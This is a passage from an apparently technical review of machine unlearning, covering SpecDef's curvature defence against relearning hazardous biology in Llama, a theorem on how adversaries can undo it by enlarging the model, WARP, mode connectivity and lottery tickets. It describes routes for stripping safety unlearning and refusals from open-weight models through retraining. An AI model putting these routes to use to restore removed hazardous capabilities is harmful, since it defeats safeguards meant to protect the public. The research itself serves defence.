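The main test used a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology through a method called ELM. Rosati and colleagues enlarged 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers, then retrained the model on WMDP biology questions three times at each of five learning rates. A run ended when accuracy passed 60%, the step budget ran out, or the model collapsed, meaning that its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had doubled. The table shows average final accuracy, with the average number of steps in brackets.

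| Model | Before retraining | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 48.2% | 60.7% (93) | 60.9% (10) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% (510) | 61.8% (66) |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% (510) | 63.1% (46) |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% (510) | 65.1% (63) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% (510) | 65.1% (23) |
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% (120) | 67.1% (20) |
| ELM with SpecDef, α = 10,000 | 20.4% | 19.5% (10, collapsed) | 19.5% (10, collapsed) |

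Testing a defence at a single learning rate can be misleading. TAR looks almost permanent at the lowest rate, but at the highest the model reaches 60% accuracy in 66 steps. Seven of the nine earlier defences tested on Llama kept accuracy below 60% for the full 510 steps at the lowest rate, but none did at the highest. A separate model trained on filtered data also reached 60% at the highest rate. The 60% target is well above the original model's score, so these recovery times include some ordinary learning as well as the return of what unlearning had removed.

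The model treated with SpecDef broke within ten steps of retraining, rather than staying usable but ignorant of biology. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success, which is reasonable because a broken model is of no use to an adversary. However, the experiment therefore does not measure how slowly a working model relearns.

The multiplier has to be large enough for the task. With α = 10,000, every attempt to relearn the biology questions collapsed. At the same setting, some runs that trained an ordinary Llama model to comply with harmful requests still succeeded, and all of them collapsed only at α = 1,000,000. A multiplier that is too small can speed up retraining. In tests on gpt-oss-20b, α = 10,000 caused collapse at all three learning rates, but with α = 1,000 and the lowest rate, the runs reached an average score of 67% after 16 steps, whereas the unprotected model needed 580 steps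 to reach 61%.

Three optimisers that account for the landscape's geometry did not overcome the defence at high multipliers either. Muon was the most successful, and its runs did not all collapse until α reached 100,000. SpecDef also worked on a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that had unlearned nudity. After retraining, the unprotected model produced nudity in an average of 119 of 205 images, and the protected one in none.

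Rescaling has a negligible effect for people who only use the model. On four general benchmarks, including MMLU, Llama's scores changed by at most one point even when α was a billion. In exact arithmetic they would not change at all, so rounding presumably explains the small differences.

### The limit theorem

The equivalent copy that retrains fastest still exists no matter which copy the developer releases. Rescaling therefore helps only if the adversary cannot find a faster copy or lacks the resources to use it, and SpecDef is not designed to hide its changes.

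Rosati and colleagues turn this into a statement about cost. They first show that SpecDef is not just one option among many. If the inputs are bounded and the parts of the network other than its weight matrices cannot amplify signals much, then any method that raises curvature without limit, while leaving the outputs alone, must work through the weight matrices. They then prove that an adversary can undo every method of this kind. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the protected network. An adversary willing to train a model about k times as large can reduce M to

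M^(1/k)

and keep the same outputs. If M is a million, a model three times as large brings it down to 100, and one six times as large brings it down to 10.

The adversary's effort grows linearly with model size but only logarithmically with the defender's multiplier, M. Squaring M takes the defender almost no effort, but it only doubles the value of k that the adversary needs. The defender also can't raise M indefinitely, because computers store numbers with limited range and precision.

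Rosati and colleagues measured the resources needed to restore fast training in SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights, after applying SpecDef to all its layers. The model needed about four times as many weights with α = 100,000, six times with α = 1,000,000 and ten times with α = 10,000,000. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These increases are small in absolute terms, but the same multiples would matter much more for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, though a government could probably still afford them. On Llama 3.1 8B, they had enough computing power to test only one protected layer. After they enlarged the model enough, it passed 60% on the biology questions in 30 to 130 steps, compared with 80 for a model without SpecDef.

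The theorem gives an amount of effort that guarantees the adversary's success, but a method that takes less effort may exist. Rosati and colleagues think this is unlikely because simpler ways of reversing the rescaling make the arithmetic unstable, though they do not prove it.

They also say that the limit applies to any method that maximises training time on unsafe tasks. This seems too broad. Undoing SpecDef restores the unlearned model's ordinary relearning speed, which for ELM meant between 20 and 120 steps in the tests above. If unlearning had destroyed the mechanisms behind the capability, the adversary would still have to rebuild them. The theorem shows that curvature cannot make up for poor removal, but it does not establish how slow relearning could be after good removal.

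### Accidents and adversaries

How useful SpecDef is depends on whether anyone is trying to defeat it. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety" setting, with no adversary, from a "security" setting, with one. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. For example, a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its customer records might find that its chatbot no longer refuses dangerous requests. SpecDef could prevent that, because the company would have no reason to try to get around it. It could also help when a training process accidentally rewards unsafe behaviour.

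SpecDef can only delay a determined adversary and make retraining more expensive. It may deter people with little skill or money, but Rosati and colleagues do not expect it to stop a state that wants to develop weapons. They also do not consider adversaries who can afford to train a model from scratch or to distil the protected model, which means training a new model to imitate its outputs. For security guarantees, they look to tools from other fields, such as hardware that checks what it is running and encryption that allows only certain computations.

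Even without an adversary, SpecDef blocks training on all data, which is a serious drawback. The company in the example could not adapt the model to its customer records. People download open weights largely because they can fine-tune them, and a developer who wanted to prevent all retraining could keep the weights private and sell access.

A better defence would raise the curvature only for hazardous data. This is possible in principle because each dataset has its own loss landscape. If text about pathogens relies on directions in a weight matrix that other text barely uses, enlarging the singular values for those directions would raise the curvature for pathogen text and leave it almost unchanged for other text. This would probably be difficult where hazardous and useful knowledge overlap, as in making a virus more dangerous and designing a vaccine against it. Rosati and colleagues left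 this to future work in February 2026.

Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues took up the problem in July 2026, in *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*. A finite-sample guarantee holds for a limited number of examples, not only as the amount of data grows without end. Defenders need this kind of guarantee because nobody has a complete collection of hazardous text. However, the October paper by Rosati and colleagues describes the guarantees of both this work and SpecDef as holding "under specified attack assumptions". They therefore cover only retraining that meets those assumptions, and fit the accidental case much better than the adversarial one.

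### Hiding the traces of unlearning

WARP (Maheri et al., ICLR 2026) also moves a model along its symmetries, but to protect privacy rather than to slow relearning. It defends against attackers who compare the original and unlearned models to identify the removed data.

Two things make such attacks easier. Unlearning usually moves the weights only a little, so the difference between the two models is close to the gradient of the removed examples. And examples with large gradients in the original model leave a clearer mark when the developer removes them. WARP therefore alternates unlearning steps with moves that reduce

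G(θ) − β ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where G is the sum of the squared gradient sizes over forget-set examples, θ₀ is the original model and β is a positive constant. The moves shrink the gradients and increase the distance from the original, while a constraint keeps the loss on the retain set almost unchanged.

Maheri and colleagues tested WARP on image classifiers after six kinds of unlearning. Each score in the table is the probability that an attack ranks a randomly chosen unlearned image above one never used in training, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

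| Unlearning method | Outputs only | Outputs only, with WARP | Weights visible | Weights visible, with WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | 0.545 | 0.516 | 0.642 | 0.614 |
| SCRUB | 0.543 | 0.526 | 0.700 | 0.657 |
| PGU | 0.636 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.533 |
| SalUn | 0.572 | 0.565 | 0.721 | 0.705 |
| SRF-ON | 0.509 | 0.506 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.725 | 0.661 | 0.938 | 0.907 |

WARP helped in all but one case, though usually not by much, and Bad Teacher still leaks badly with it. The exception was SCRUB when attackers could see the weights and accepted almost no false alarms. There, WARP made forgotten images slightly easier to identify. The headline 92% reduction in the attacker's advantage is for PGU with the weights visible. The scores in the table imply a reduction of about 79%, if the advantage is the score minus 0.5, as it is in the paper's figures for attacks on outputs.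 Test accuracy fell by about one point for NegGrad+ and changed by less than half a point for the other methods.

Rescaling the weights was more effective against attempts to reconstruct the forgotten images. Over 100 images removed with NegGrad+, the average quality of the reconstructions fell from 10.7 to 7.4 decibels on a standard scale of similarity to the original, and they no longer showed recognisable features of the forgotten images.

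Smaller gradients on the forget set might also make the first relearning steps less effective, and Maheri and colleagues suggest studying whether WARP could make unlearning harder to reverse. SpecDef's limit would apply here too, since moving the weights along an exact symmetry doesn't remove the equivalent copies of the model that can be retrained faster.

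## Are intact and unlearned models joined by low-loss paths?

Symmetries cannot turn an unlearned model back into the original, so the most pessimistic view also requires low-loss paths, or very short distances, between parameter settings that have the removed capability and settings that have lost it. Nearly all research on such paths concerns pairs of networks that learned the same task, and researchers have only recently applied it to unlearning.

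### Curved paths and reordered neurons

In 2018 two groups, led by Garipov and by Draxler, found that simple curves of almost constant loss join networks trained from different random starting points. Cheng and Amiri describe how to find one. The experimenter fixes the two ends of the curve and trains the point in between to minimise the average loss along its length,

∫ L(φ(t)) ‖φ′(t)‖ dt / ∫ ‖φ′(t)‖ dt,

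where ‖φ′(t)‖ is the speed at which the curve moves through weight space. Weighting by speed makes every stretch count in proportion to its length.

The straight line between two such networks usually crosses a high barrier. Frankle and colleagues studied this linear case in 2020 in work on sparse subnetworks called lottery tickets. A year later, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that neuron order accounts for most of the barrier. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) states the conjecture informally: if two networks are wide enough, then with high probability some reordering of the second one's neurons makes the barrier between them small. If this is true, most trained networks would lie in a single basin, a region of low loss without internal barriers, once their neurons were in matching order.

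Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture in *Git Re-Basin* (2022). Their main method, weight matching, assumes that two neurons do the same job if their incoming and outgoing weights are similar. For networks A and B with one hidden layer, it looks for the reordering matrix P that maximises

⟨W₁ᴬ, P W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, W₂ᴮ Pᵀ⟩,

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights into and out of the layer, and the brackets mean multiplying corresponding entries and adding them up. This is an assignment problem, like pairing workers with jobs, and a standard algorithm solves it exactly. In deeper networks the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours. Finding the best combination is then NP-hard, so the method improves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed.

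The two-neuron network shows how matching can lower the loss between two models. Let A have neurons with input and output weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so that it computes x. Let B have neurons (−0.9, −1.1) and (1.1, 0.9), so that it computes 0.99x. Weight matching swaps B's neurons because this raises their similarity to A's from −4 to +4. Halfway between A and the swapped B, the network computes 0.9975x. Without the swap, the halfway network's output is close to zero and its loss is about 1.

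*Git Re-Basin* also includes activation matching, which pairs neurons that respond alike to the same data, and a method that adjusts the reordering to lower the loss between the two models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this last method removed the barrier completely for a modified ResNet. But Ito and colleagues report that Ainsworth and colleagues had to widen a ResNet-20 by a factor of 32, or a VGG-16 by a factor of four, before reordering sufficiently reduced the barrier on CIFAR-10.

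### The wider symmetries of transformers

Reordering neurons is not enough for transformers, which have several other symmetries. Each attention head compares words by multiplying queries by keys, so any invertible matrix M can go into the query weights if its inverse goes into the key weights:

W_Q → W_Q M and W_K → W_K M⁻ᵀ.

The two changes cancel in the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. The scaling and rotation of queries and keys in earlier experiments are special cases of this symmetry. Value and output weights can be transformed in a similar way, with W_V → W_V M and W_O → M⁻¹W_O. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads doesn't change its output either.

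The last symmetry affects the whole network. Every layer of a transformer reads from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its result back. If all the weights that write to the stream apply the same rotation and all the weights that read from it undo it, the outputs stay the same. The symmetry is exact when the network normalises the stream by its length alone, and networks with the older LayerNorm can be rewritten in that form.

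Position encoding can remove some of this freedom. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) analyse rotary encoding, which many current language models use. It rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on word position, and M cancels only if applying it before or after those rotations gives the same result. For a head with 128 dimensions, this cuts the number of free values in M from 16,384 to 128. Multiplying all the queries by one number and dividing the keys by it still cancels, so rotary encoding does not block the rescaling that made BERT-Tiny relearn 11 times faster.

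### Straight paths between language models

Theus and colleagues used these symmetries in a method called learned matching. It starts from weight matching, measures the loss at random points near the middle of the line, and adjusts the transformation of one model to reduce that loss. For small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.69 without matching, 0.36 with weight matching and zero with learned matching. When learned matching could reorder the residual stream but not rotate it, the barrier was 0.45. For a small GPT-2 language model, learned matching reduced the barrier from 4.35 to 0.41.

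*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended the approach by transforming both models at once. Most of its tests used Pythia, a family of language models that comes in pairs, one trained on the full dataset and the other on a version without duplicates. The table gives loss barriers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

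| Pair of models | No matching | Weight matching | Both models transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million weights | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

A barrier of 0.18 means that perplexity at the worst point on the path is about 1.2 times its value at the ends. For OLMo the ratio is 4.6, so size alone does not guarantee a low-loss path.

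These results are impressive, but WikiText perplexity overstates how good the paths are. The perplexity of the largest Pythia pair is about 13 at both ends and only 9.7 a tenth of the way along. Symmetries do not change the outputs of the models at the ends, so the search, which was trained on WikiText, must have partly fitted the models in between to that data. Those models do much worse on other tests. The original one-billion-weight Pythia answers 83.9% of the science questions in SciQ correctly, while the matched intermediate model answers 64.4%. On ARC-Easy, another set of science questions, accuracy drops from 56.7% to 37.2%. A path can therefore have low loss on general text and still pass through models that lack particular abilities, which is the result unlearning aims for.

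A measured barrier is also only an upper limit, because a better search might find a lower one. Li and Shen prove that transforming both models gives no more freedom than transforming one, yet transforming both lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18 for models with 160 million weights, because the search went better. An inadequate search probably explains why Tran and colleagues found no linear connectivity between transformers when they reinitialised and retrained the whole model on large datasets. They matched weights without using the loss, and weight matching achieves very little in the table above. They acknowledge that ruling out a straight path would take a complete list of a deep network's symmetries and a way to prove that a given matching is the best one, and nobody has either.

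### Width instead of matching

Very wide networks may not need their neurons matched before averaging. Ito and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers separately and averaged their weights without matching. The averaged model was only 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the originals for a VGG-11 at 16 times its normal width, and 2.7 points less accurate for a ResNet-20 at 32 times. Shuffling the neurons at random before averaging did little harm. The loss barrier also nearly vanished once they recalibrated the averaged model's confidence.

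The explanation is that the two networks hardly interfere with each other. In these wide classifiers only a few neurons per layer are strongly active, and the two networks mostly use different ones. One network's weights therefore give almost zero when they act on the other's activations. At layer ℓ of a mixture with a share λ of network a, the output is approximately

λ^ℓ fₐ + (1 − λ)^ℓ f_b,

where fₐ and f_b are the outputs of the original networks at that layer. Halfway along the line, and without normalisation, ten layers would shrink both contributions by a factor of 1,024. Shrinking them equally doesn't change which label scores highest, so the average acts like a vote between the two networks.

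The effect depends on how the networks were trained. Large barriers returned when Ito and colleagues made weight decay (the steady shrinking of weights during training) 30 times weaker. They also worked mainly with simple image datasets, and nobody builds language models at 32 times their useful width.

### Why the number of copies matters little

Each feed-forward layer in the one-billion-weight Pythia model has 8,192 neurons, so the number of ways to order the neurons in a single layer has more than 28,000 digits. Each ordering gives an intact copy of the original model, so one might expect at least one copy to be close to any unlearned model.

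Although the copies are not scattered at random, there are far too few of them to crowd the space. The same layer has about 34 million weights, and halving the radius of a ball in N dimensions divides its volume by 2ᴺ. If the copies were scattered at random through a ball, at least 2ᴺ would be needed for one to be likely to lie within half the ball's radius of a given point. With 34 million dimensions, 2ᴺ has about ten million digits.

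Having more symmetric copies of the original model would not make relearning easier, because the copies all compute the same function and training only needs to reach the nearest one. For an unlearned model, the nearest is almost certainly the original itself, since unlearning starts there and usually changes the weights only a little.

Training cannot always reach the other copies, either. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged et al., 2021) proves that gradient descent with infinitely small steps never makes two different neurons identical in finite time. Its example is a loss with two weights and two equivalent minima, at (1, 2) and (2, 1). A run that starts with the first weight smaller than the second must keep them in that order, so it can reach only (1, 2). Neurons with several weights each can swap weights without ever being identical, so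 the result does not strictly prevent training from reaching another copy in real networks.

Spare neurons can join the reordered copies of a solution, as in the two-neuron network. Şimşek and colleagues count these copies for smooth activation functions. If a task needs at least three neurons in one hidden layer and the solution is unique apart from reordering, a three-neuron network has six isolated copies. Adding a fourth neuron turns them into 60 flat pieces that connect with one another. But every point in the connected set computes the same function, so moving through it cannot restore a lost capability.

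Whether low-loss paths join solutions that are not copies of each other depends on how the networks were trained. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) study solutions of two-layer ReLU networks that have the properties a given optimiser is known to produce, such as weights of limited size. They prove that these solutions form a connected set if the network is wide enough. For the optimiser Muon, the required width can be enormous, because it is four times the number of ways a neuron can divide the training examples into those that activate it and those that don't. They also construct a small network in which AdamW (a common variant of Adam) and Muon both reach zero loss, but every path between the two solutions passes through higher loss. In their GPT-2 experiments, they found low-loss paths even between models trained with different optimisers.

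### Paths between two unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri brought mode connectivity to unlearning in 2026. Their definition has two sides, because an unlearned model should do well on one dataset and badly on another. Take two models, θ₁ and θ₂, unlearned from the same original. A path φ between them qualifies if, for every t,

L(retain; φ(t)) ≤ (1 − t) L(retain; θ₁) + t L(retain; θ₂)

and

L(forget; φ(t)) ≥ (1 − t) L(forget; θ₁) + t L(forget; θ₂).

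A barrier on the forget set is therefore a sudden fall in loss, where the path runs through a model that remembers.

Smooth paths were common in most of their tests. On TOFU, they measured how much worse forgetting was along the path than at its worse end. The table gives the largest such difference, averaged over the forget-set scores, for three model sizes.

| Share of data to forget | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
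|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Larger models and larger forget sets have smoother paths, but Cheng and Amiri found that unlearning also worked less well in these cases. A smooth path is unsurprising when both models remember much of the forget set, so this result is weak evidence that scale connects intact and unlearned models. The barrier was also higher for a forget set chosen to be hard (18.5) than for an easy one (10.3).

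Loss barriers between unlearned models can be higher when their training procedures differ. When two runs differed only in their random seed, the largest barrier was 3.0. It rose to 8.8 when one run used curriculum learning, which presents examples in a planned order, and to 8.1 when one used an optimiser that accounts for curvature. When both runs used the same technique, the barriers were small again. Unlearned models therefore seem to occupy several separate regions, although a better search might have found lower barriers here too.

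Models along a smooth path can also differ in ways that the main scores don't measure. On MUSE's news articles, verbatim recall and factual knowledge barely changed along a path between two models unlearned with RMU, but the score for leaking what was in the training data varied between −100 and +100.

Cheng and Amiri also used the paths to make unlearning more durable. They averaged the weights of three models along a path with those of its two endpoints, then trained the result on ordinary Wikipedia text. Models unlearned with plain NPO soon began to answer WMDP's cybersecurity questions again, while the averaged model was much more resistant to this relearning. They attribute this to the flatter loss landscape around the average, as Fan and colleagues did for SAM. Before any relearning, averaging also lowered WMDP accuracy from 24.1% to 21.5%, but this gain means little because both figures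 are below the 25% expected from guessing.

### From the original to the unlearned model

This finding and Siddiqui and colleagues' image experiments, in which a barrier tended to accompany resistance to relearning, can both hold. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a barrier between the original and the unlearned model, whereas Cheng and Amiri looked for smooth paths between two unlearned models. An unlearned model would be well protected if it sat in the middle of a broad region of models that had all forgotten, with a barrier between that region and the original.

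Most language models don't seem to have such a ridge. Chen and colleagues found no barrier between the original and the unlearned model for any method except one based on pruning. Cheng and Amiri add detail by following the straight line

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ₀ + t θᵤ

from the original model θ₀ to the unlearned model θᵤ. Forgetting does not build up evenly. For much of the way the model behaves almost like the original, and strong forgetting begins only after the weights have moved past some threshold. The model stops reproducing text word for word first and loses the underlying facts later.

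Late forgetting could help explain fast relearning. Suppose the loss on the forget set rises in proportion to t⁴ along the line from the original model (t = 0) to the unlearned one (t = 1). Moving a tenth of the way back from the unlearned model undoes about a third of the increase. The loss keeps falling all the way back to the original, and it falls fastest at the start. Relearning need not follow this line, and the real curves may have a different shape, but a model with this profile would be easy to push back towards its old behaviour.

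Curved low-loss paths probably exist whether or not unlearning worked. The original model, the unlearned model and the retrained baseline can all have low loss on the retain set. If separately trained networks are generally mode connected, a curve of low loss on that data should join the original to each of the other two. But the baseline relearns slowly, so the existence of such a curve cannot be what makes relearning fast.

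Finding a path also requires access to more models and many more steps than relearning does. Every method described here starts from the weights of both models, and anyone who has the original does not need to rebuild the capability. Li and Shen ran their search for 50,000 steps on most of the Pythia models, while Rosati and colleagues retrained an unlearned Llama model in an average of 120 steps or fewer. Relearning is fast because the slope near the unlearned model leads quickly to the capability, and a long, indirect path with low loss does not create such a slope.

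### Barriers to the retrained baseline

If unlearning worked perfectly, an unlearned model would be as well connected to a retrained baseline as a second baseline is. Cheng and Amiri drew straight lines from unlearned models to the baseline on TOFU and found that forgetting scores did not change smoothly along them for any method except NPO, even when the models at both ends were about equally useful. They did not match neurons first, but this matters less than usual because models on TOFU normally start from the same pretrained network. In Chen and colleagues' relearning test, also on TOFU, NPO models recovered less of what they had forgotten than models unlearned with gradient ascent, GradDiff or RMU. Together, the results suggest that a smoother path to the baseline may go with more durable forgetting, though the evidence rests on one method.

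Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, did account for neuron order. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and unlearned by continuing to train on the retain set. They used the size of each image's gradients during training to estimate its privacy loss, which bounds how much leaving that image out could change the distribution of trained weights. They then formed five forget sets of 1,000 images each, ranging from low to high privacy loss.

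Before unlearning, the barrier between the original model and a retrained baseline was larger for forget sets with a higher privacy loss. After unlearning, it fell to about the level found between two separately trained baselines. That level is the right comparison because even two baselines may have a barrier between them after their neurons are matched. The original model's barrier with a baseline was larger than the barrier between two baselines, so the forget set must have contributed to it, in addition to any effect of neuron order.

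Unlearning was also slower where the barriers were higher. Sepahvand and colleagues prove that, for training with added noise, the number of steps sufficient to unlearn one image grows with the logarithm of its privacy loss. In their experiments with ordinary training, forget sets with a higher privacy loss also took longer to unlearn.

They did not test relearning, and a normal barrier may not be enough to prevent it. In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, a network unlearned in a similar way regained some of its accuracy on the forgotten images. The forget sets and training lengths differ between the two studies, so the comparison is loose. Measuring the barrier and the recovery time on the same models would give a better comparison.

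### Does a missing path mean a different mechanism?

In a 2023 paper on what they called mechanistic mode connectivity, Lubana and colleagues found, according to Cheng and Amiri, that two models joined by a straight path with no loss barrier rely on similar features of the input. If the same were true of unlearning, measuring the loss along a straight line between the intact and unlearned models would test, with little compute, whether the mechanism behind a capability was still there.

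Cheng and Amiri also conclude that unlearning works by a different mechanism from retraining, because most unlearned models have no smooth straight line to the retrained baseline. The conclusion is plausible, since methods such as RMU were never designed to imitate retraining, but a missing line is weak evidence for it. The two-neuron network and its swapped copy have a barrier of 1 between them even though their mechanisms are identical. Matching the neurons first removes such barriers only when the search for the right permutation succeeds.

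Ito and colleagues' wide classifiers also raise a doubt about the original inference. A low-loss straight line joins them because they use largely separate sets of neurons, so the line is not evidence that they share any machinery in the same place. They may still respond to the same features, since both learned the same task from the same images. But in a wide enough network, a low-loss line could join an intact model that has the machinery to an unlearned model that has lost it.

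For ordinary language models, the lack of a barrier between the original and unlearned versions fits the other evidence that unlearning leaves the machinery mostly intact, but adds little to it. Averaging the weights of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually works well, so we would expect no barrier after almost any short fine-tuning run. Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts is much stronger evidence.

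## Can spare subnetworks or random directions restore the function?

A removed capability could also return without a path back to the original model. A large network has far more weights than most tasks need, so another part of it might perform the lost function, or training might find a new solution by moving the weights along almost any set of directions.

### Lottery tickets

Researchers can often set more than 90% of a trained network's weights to zero with little loss of accuracy, but a network that starts out this sparse usually trains badly. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found exceptions. Their hypothesis is that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained on its own, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of steps. They call it a winning ticket, and find one as follows:

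1. Give the network random weights θ₀ and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Set the smallest weights to zero.
4. Rewind the surviving weights to their values in θ₀.

Repeating the cycle finds smaller tickets than pruning once. In small image classifiers, the tickets had at most 10–20% of the original weights. A ticket with 21% of the weights of a digit classifier reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Giving the same connections new random starting values made reaching the lowest loss take about two and a half times as long, so the original starting values matter as well as the connections.

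A winning ticket can learn a task but can't perform it until it has been trained on the data, and Frankle and Carbin could identify one only by first training the full network. The lottery ticket hypothesis therefore gives no reason to think that a spare subnetwork already holds a removed capability. Frankle and Carbin also conjecture that large networks are easier to train because they contain more potential tickets, but they describe this as untested, and a retrained baseline of the same size would have the same advantage.

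Rewinding to the start fails on larger networks. The tickets for two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, ended 3.2 and 2.4 percentage points below the full networks. To explain the failures, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of a network from the same weights, with the examples in different random orders. They called the network stable if there was no barrier on the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. Only their smallest network was stable from the start. ResNet-20 became stable after 3% of its training and ResNet-50 after 20%. The sparse subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they were stable too, which for the larger networks required rewinding to slightly after the start of training.

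Once a network is stable, further training runs end in the same linearly connected region regardless of data order. A pretrained language model has probably passed that point, so different relearning runs may also end in the same region. This is a guess, because Frankle and colleagues studied image classifiers continuing their original training, not models that had lost a capability.

### Subnetworks that need no training

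A stronger version of the hypothesis is that a large random network already contains a subnetwork that performs the task without training. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved this for ReLU networks in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. For any target network with l layers and bounded weights, a random network with 2l layers and enough neurons per layer will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork whose output is within a chosen error ε of the target's for every bounded input.

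The proof builds each target weight from random ones. Suppose the target multiplies its input x by 0.6. A wide random network probably contains a neuron with an input weight near 0.75 and an output weight near 0.8, which turns positive inputs into about 0.6x. It probably also contains a neuron with weights near −0.75 and −0.8, which does the same for negative inputs. Pruning keeps these two neurons and disconnects the others.

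Searching for one good match per weight takes a very wide network. For a target network with l layers of d neurons each, the original proof needs a width of roughly d⁵l²/ε², where ε is the allowed error. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) greatly reduces this width by approximating each target weight with a sum of several random weights. Twenty random numbers have more than a million subsets, so one of them probably has a sum very close to the target weight. *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020) also shows that the number of neurons per target weight needs to grow only logarithmically with most of the quantities involved.

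*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to attention. The query and key weights affect the attention scores only through their product, so pruning two random matrices can make their product approximate the target's. The proof also covers whole transformers without normalisation layers, but nearly all current language models have these layers.

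The target function in these theorems could be a removed capability, but the theorems apply to untrained networks, whose random weights contain no information about virology or any other subject. That information must come from choosing which weights to keep, which is a form of training. Malach and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can always find the best subnetwork, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard. But this is a worst-case result, and ordinary training usually works despite being equally hard in the worst case.

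The theorems also require the random network to be larger than the target, so they do not imply that an unlearned model contains a copy of the original, which has the same number of weights. They might imply that it contains much smaller networks with the capability, but only if its weights were random, and training has made them non-random. Removing whole neurons is also much less powerful than removing individual weights. Malach and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, removing neurons can achieve only what training the last layer alone could.

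### Training along random directions

The claim that a function can return from "many directions" has a precise version. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained networks along a limited number of random directions. If a network has D weights, they set

θ = θ₀ + Pφ,

where θ₀ is the starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and φ is a list of d numbers. Training changes only φ. The smallest d at which training succeeds is the intrinsic dimension of the task.

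A digit classifier with 199,210 weights reached 90% of full performance when trained along only about 750 random directions. The number of directions needed, called the intrinsic dimension, varied by a factor of only 1.33 across 20 networks of different shapes, while the number of weights varied by a factor of 24. Nearly every added weight therefore added a dimension to the set of solutions. This is strong evidence that large networks have a great deal of freedom in how they perform a task.

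A linear example shows what that freedom implies. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights in 100 groups of ten, and it performs a task exactly when the weights in each group add up to a required total. The 100 requirements leave 900 dimensions free, so the solutions form a flat, 900-dimensional set. If Aθ = b expresses the requirements, training along d random directions has to solve

APφ = b − Aθ₀,

which is 100 equations in d unknowns. With d = 100, the matrix AP is square and almost surely invertible, so there is exactly one solution. With d = 99, there are more equations than unknowns, and a solution almost surely does not exist. A random 100-dimensional subspace therefore meets the set of solutions with probability 1, and a random 99-dimensional one misses it with probability 1.

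This result does not depend on the starting point, so a model that has just lost the capability needs 100 random directions, the same number as a model that never had it.

Nor does the result imply that the solution is nearby. With all 1,000 directions available, gradient descent on the squared errors heads straight for the nearest solution. If that solution is a distance of 1 away, the nearest one within a random subspace is usually farther:

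| Random directions | Median distance to the nearest solution in the subspace |
|---|---|
| 99 | no solution |
| 100 | about 45 |
| 110 | about 9 |
| 200 | about 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 |

Once d is well above 100, the distance is about √(901/(d − 99)). Almost any set of 100 directions contains a way to restore the function, but it usually requires changing the weights far more than ordinary training would.

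### Why the starting point can matter

Li and colleagues warn that the rule for flat sets does not carry over to solution sets of every shape. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, worked out a more general version. They consider all weight settings with a loss below some target and ask how much of the view from the starting point this set fills. Their measure, the local angular dimension, behaves like an ordinary dimension. A random subspace of dimension d will very probably miss the set if

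d + d_local < D,

and above that threshold it will very probably meet the set, or at least the region that the set encloses. Larsen and colleagues compare this to looking into the night sky in a random direction and hoping to see the moon, which is more likely the closer the moon is.

For a bowl-shaped loss, the local angular dimension is at least roughly

Σᵢ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²),

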